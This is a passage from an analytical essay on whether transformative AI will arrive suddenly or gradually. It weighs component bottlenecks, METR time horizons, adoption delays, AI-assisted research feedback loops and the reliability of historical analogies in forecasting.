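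Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely hardware, scanning and neuroscience each are to be the last component ready. In each of 100,000 runs, his program randomly drew the required level of detail, the budget, future computer prices, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. As in the weakest-link model, emulation became possible once all three components were ready. Hardware came last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used another set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in 32% and neuroscience in 51%. In the main version, excluding runs in which computers never became powerful enough, half of the dates for emulation fell between 2053 and 2080.

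When scanning or neuroscience was the last component to arrive, $1 million typically bought fewer than 1,000 emulations at the start, but in extreme cases it bought billions. Sandberg is unsure how plausible those cases are, and he describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. One of these guesses was a standard deviation of 30 years for the neuroscience date, and a component with such an uncertain date will often come last.

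Scanning has improved considerably since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about half a billion synapses. A human brain is more than a million times as large as that sample, so the volume researchers can map would have to double about 20 times to cover one. Neuron models are harder to assess. Researchers have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but in 2025 they still lacked a model that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour.

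If an emulation only needs to model neurons as sending simple pulses, computing is already ahead of the other components and the overhang is growing. If it needs to model the electrical activity within each neuron, it requires 10,000 times as much computing power, which would take about 27 more years to reach at a doubling every two years, so computing could still be the last component ready.

AI developers already spend heavily on computing, which fits the gradual case better. But training a language model takes far more computing power than running one copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), while generating a token takes about two. Computers that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate about 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, enough to run roughly 350,000 copies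 at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower because generating text uses the chips less efficiently, but some overhang exists even when computing power is the limiting component.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of task. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that making many copies of an AI doesn't by itself cause a jump in progress. A company can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but those computers already had a slightly worse one. Similarly, 350,000 copies of a new language model would mostly replace copies of the previous model. This argument is weaker if a small improvement makes a model reliable enough to finish long tasks, as in the earlier example of coding agents.

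### Using AI before it is complete

A digital camera with no memory was almost useless, but people can use an AI system that lacks an important skill if they supply that skill themselves, which weakens premise 3.

AI Impacts examines a similar argument to the component one, which it calls "uneven skills". To replace a driver, a car must be at least adequate at every part of driving. By the time it is adequate at the hardest part, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists might suddenly become much safer. One reply is that this should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. Another is that people can often use a machine's strong skills before it can do the whole job. Drivers used computers to find their way long before computers could drive. This doesn't work for every skill, though. A computer's fast reactions, for example, are of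 little use while a person is steering.

Hanson's *Why age of em will happen* uses physical work as a precedent. Machines have been taking over physical tasks for a long time, but people still do many by hand, and no single general machine took over all the tasks at once. He thinks computers could take over mental work in a similarly gradual way.

Even if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, the last few may still matter more than the earlier ones. Suppose a worker divides a job with AI, and the AI's share takes almost no time. If AI does 50% of the work, the worker can finish twice as many jobs. At 90% the worker can finish ten times as many, and at 99%, a hundred times as many. At 100%, the number of workers no longer limits output. In practice, something else would probably limit output first, such as customers, energy or materials.

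*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a more general case for gradual arrival. Most technologies combine many small innovations, and engineers can usually get fairly good results without some of them. If they can do something well after a year of work, they can probably do it slightly less well after nine-tenths of a year. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows in some ways and better in others, and they improved through many separate inventions.

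The essay allows two exceptions. Progress can jump if a technology does nothing until every part is in place, as with an atomic bomb, or if so few people are working on it that one team can make several advances in a row, as the Wright brothers did. The second exception is unlikely to apply to AI, because thousands of well-funded researchers now work on it. Whether the first applies depends on whether general intelligence is useless until it is complete, like a bomb, or useful in partial form, like a gun. Today's language models already do useful work despite obvious gaps, which is evidence that general intelligence is more like a gun in this respect.

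### No agreed parts list or target

Sasson knew which parts a digital camera contained because he had built one. He could also calculate when cameras would reach his target of 2 million pixels, although buyers turned out to accept far fewer. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

People disagree about which components transformative AI still lacks. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main gap was continual learning, the ability to improve on the job as a new employee does. A language model can read notes from earlier sessions, but its weights normally stay the same while people use it. Longer memory might make up for this, as compression made up for scarce memory in cameras. Others consider reliability the limiting component. If they are right, today's methods might need only more training. Robots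 are essential in Newman's account, but someone who expects AI to transform the economy mainly through office work or research could leave them out.

The nearest equivalent to a pixel count may be METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Newer models have completed much longer tasks.

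A forecaster could choose a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, as the target. The horizon was one hour in March 2025, so it would have to double 7.4 times. It would reach the target in the middle of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or in autumn 2027 if each took four. Because progress is this fast, even a large error in the target changes the date little. If the right target were six times as long, an error about the size of Sasson's, the horizon would reach it only 18 months later at the slower rate, or ten months later at the faster one.

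Choosing the wrong measure would matter much more. Sasson's pixel count did not include the cost of memory or the number of people with a computer. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that METR can score, while much real work involves unclear requests, unwritten information and colleagues. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. A system could reach a one-month horizon on these tasks and still lack a component it needs to be useful elsewhere.

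### From capability to adoption

Premise 4 can also fail after every technical component is ready. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that people and organisations take time to change their habits, rules and ways of working.

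Safety concerns cause much of the delay. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but independent researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to test a new tool slowly, however capable it is.

The history of factory motors supports this view, although AI might do some of the reorganising itself. New companies could also build their operations around AI from the start and compete with firms that are slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for AI that assists people than for AI that can run an organisation, but they doubt companies would quickly give such systems control of anything important.

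Newman accepts that regulation, politics and shortages will slow AI down, but only "for a while". To illustrate this, he imagines a company or country sending 10,000 robots to the asteroid Ceres in 2055. The robots double their number every year for ten years and every six months for the next ten, reaching about ten trillion by 2075. The usual obstacles do not apply on Ceres because the robots need no permits and take no one's job.

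The arithmetic is right, but Newman's scenario assumes robots that can build all their own equipment from local rock. It shows how quickly an economy without people could grow if that technology existed. We can learn little from it about how quickly offices and hospitals will adopt AI before then, and three decades pass in the scenario before the robots land.

AI Impacts has another reason to doubt that crossing a threshold produces a sudden gain in value. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers might spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its value for money would barely jump. This argument holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. Camera makers did not know that 300,000 pixels and a built-in screen would be enough.

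### AI that helps build its own components

No digital camera could design the cheap memory chip it lacked, but AI can help with AI research. If a better system speeds up the work on its successor, the missing components could arrive faster than their past trends suggest. (Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, so the feedback is not entirely new.)

AI Impacts replies that such feedback loops are common and very rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that feedback would probably build up gradually, because AI that speeds up research slightly will exist before AI that speeds it up a lot. Progress would accelerate earlier and people would see it happening.

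Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the amount of research done per month, and that each doubling needs k times as much research as the previous one. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × k/2.

The doublings speed up if k is below 2, but if k is above 2, they slow down even though AI is doing more of the research.

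Past research gives very different values of k. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that makes k about 1.15. At that value, if the first doubling took a year, the second would take seven months and the third four, and in theory infinitely many would fit into 28 months.

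*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the same economists' estimate that research productivity across the whole economy halves about every 13 years. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years. Over that time, the research needed for a given percentage gain rises about 6.5 times. With k at 6.5, if the first doubling took one year, the second would take more than three years and the third more than ten. Both values come from research done by people, and neither measures how hard AI research becomes when AI does it.

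Doubling the number of AI researchers may also not double the rate of progress. Sandberg argued in 2010 that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If every doubling includes six months of experiments that AI cannot speed up, progress can never exceed two doublings a year. Growth would still be very fast, but it would be exponential instead of reaching infinity in a finite time. The supply of chips could limit progress in a similar way, because AI researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

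### How much weight a historical analogy can bear

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely with AGI than with technologies in general, where such jumps are rare, though it considers the question open. One argument it considered is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. It replied that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. The page appears to date from about 2018, before the language models now in use, so it does not account for recent progress. That progress would bear on the conclusion mainly if it included large jumps on measures that researchers had already been trying to improve.

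Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about transformative AI come less from technical facts than from beliefs about history. They think people who expect transformation soon have a lot to prove, because they must show that machines can be intelligent and people can recognise it, that long-term historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The historian Henry Adams reasoned this way in 1909, when he projected that the pace of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

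They criticise sceptics for the same habit. Theodore Modis, who prefers S-curves to exponential curves, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected adoption to level off at about 72%. In the United States it later reached about 92%. Modis had treated his figure as a rough illustration, but an S-curve fitted to early data can easily put the ceiling in the wrong place, and the same may happen with adoption figures for generative AI.

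Their criticism applies only partly to the component argument, which requires each component to reach a certain level but does not require exponential growth to continue indefinitely. Sasson's forecast would have been just as good if Moore's law had ended in 2000. But the argument assumes that every necessary component will eventually reach its level, and fusion power shows that a technology can improve for decades without becoming practical. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures, in which bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly. A list of components cannot show which is most likely if nobody knows whether the list is complete.

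Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested whether analogies improve forecasts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past cases, rated how closely each one matched and noted which decision it implied. An administrator then turned their answers into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time, or 60% if the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

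The results favour using several cases and rating them before deciding what to predict, which makes it harder to pick the digital camera just because it gives the desired answer. However, the test was easier than forecasting transformative AI. The experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, and conflicts have many close precedents, whereas nobody has direct experience of a technology that can do most human work. The forecast also depends on the choice of analogy. Someone who considers factory motors the closest case would expect adoption to take more than twice as long as someone who chooses digital cameras would.

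Forecasts of advanced AI are even further apart. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over most AI research in 2027. Two months later, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any office role. Newman expects the critical threshold to be decades away, which he says makes him a sceptic in parts of the AI community.

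Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different things. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the equivalent survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when Grace's team asked in 2023 when machines could fully take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled idea of what they were forecasting.
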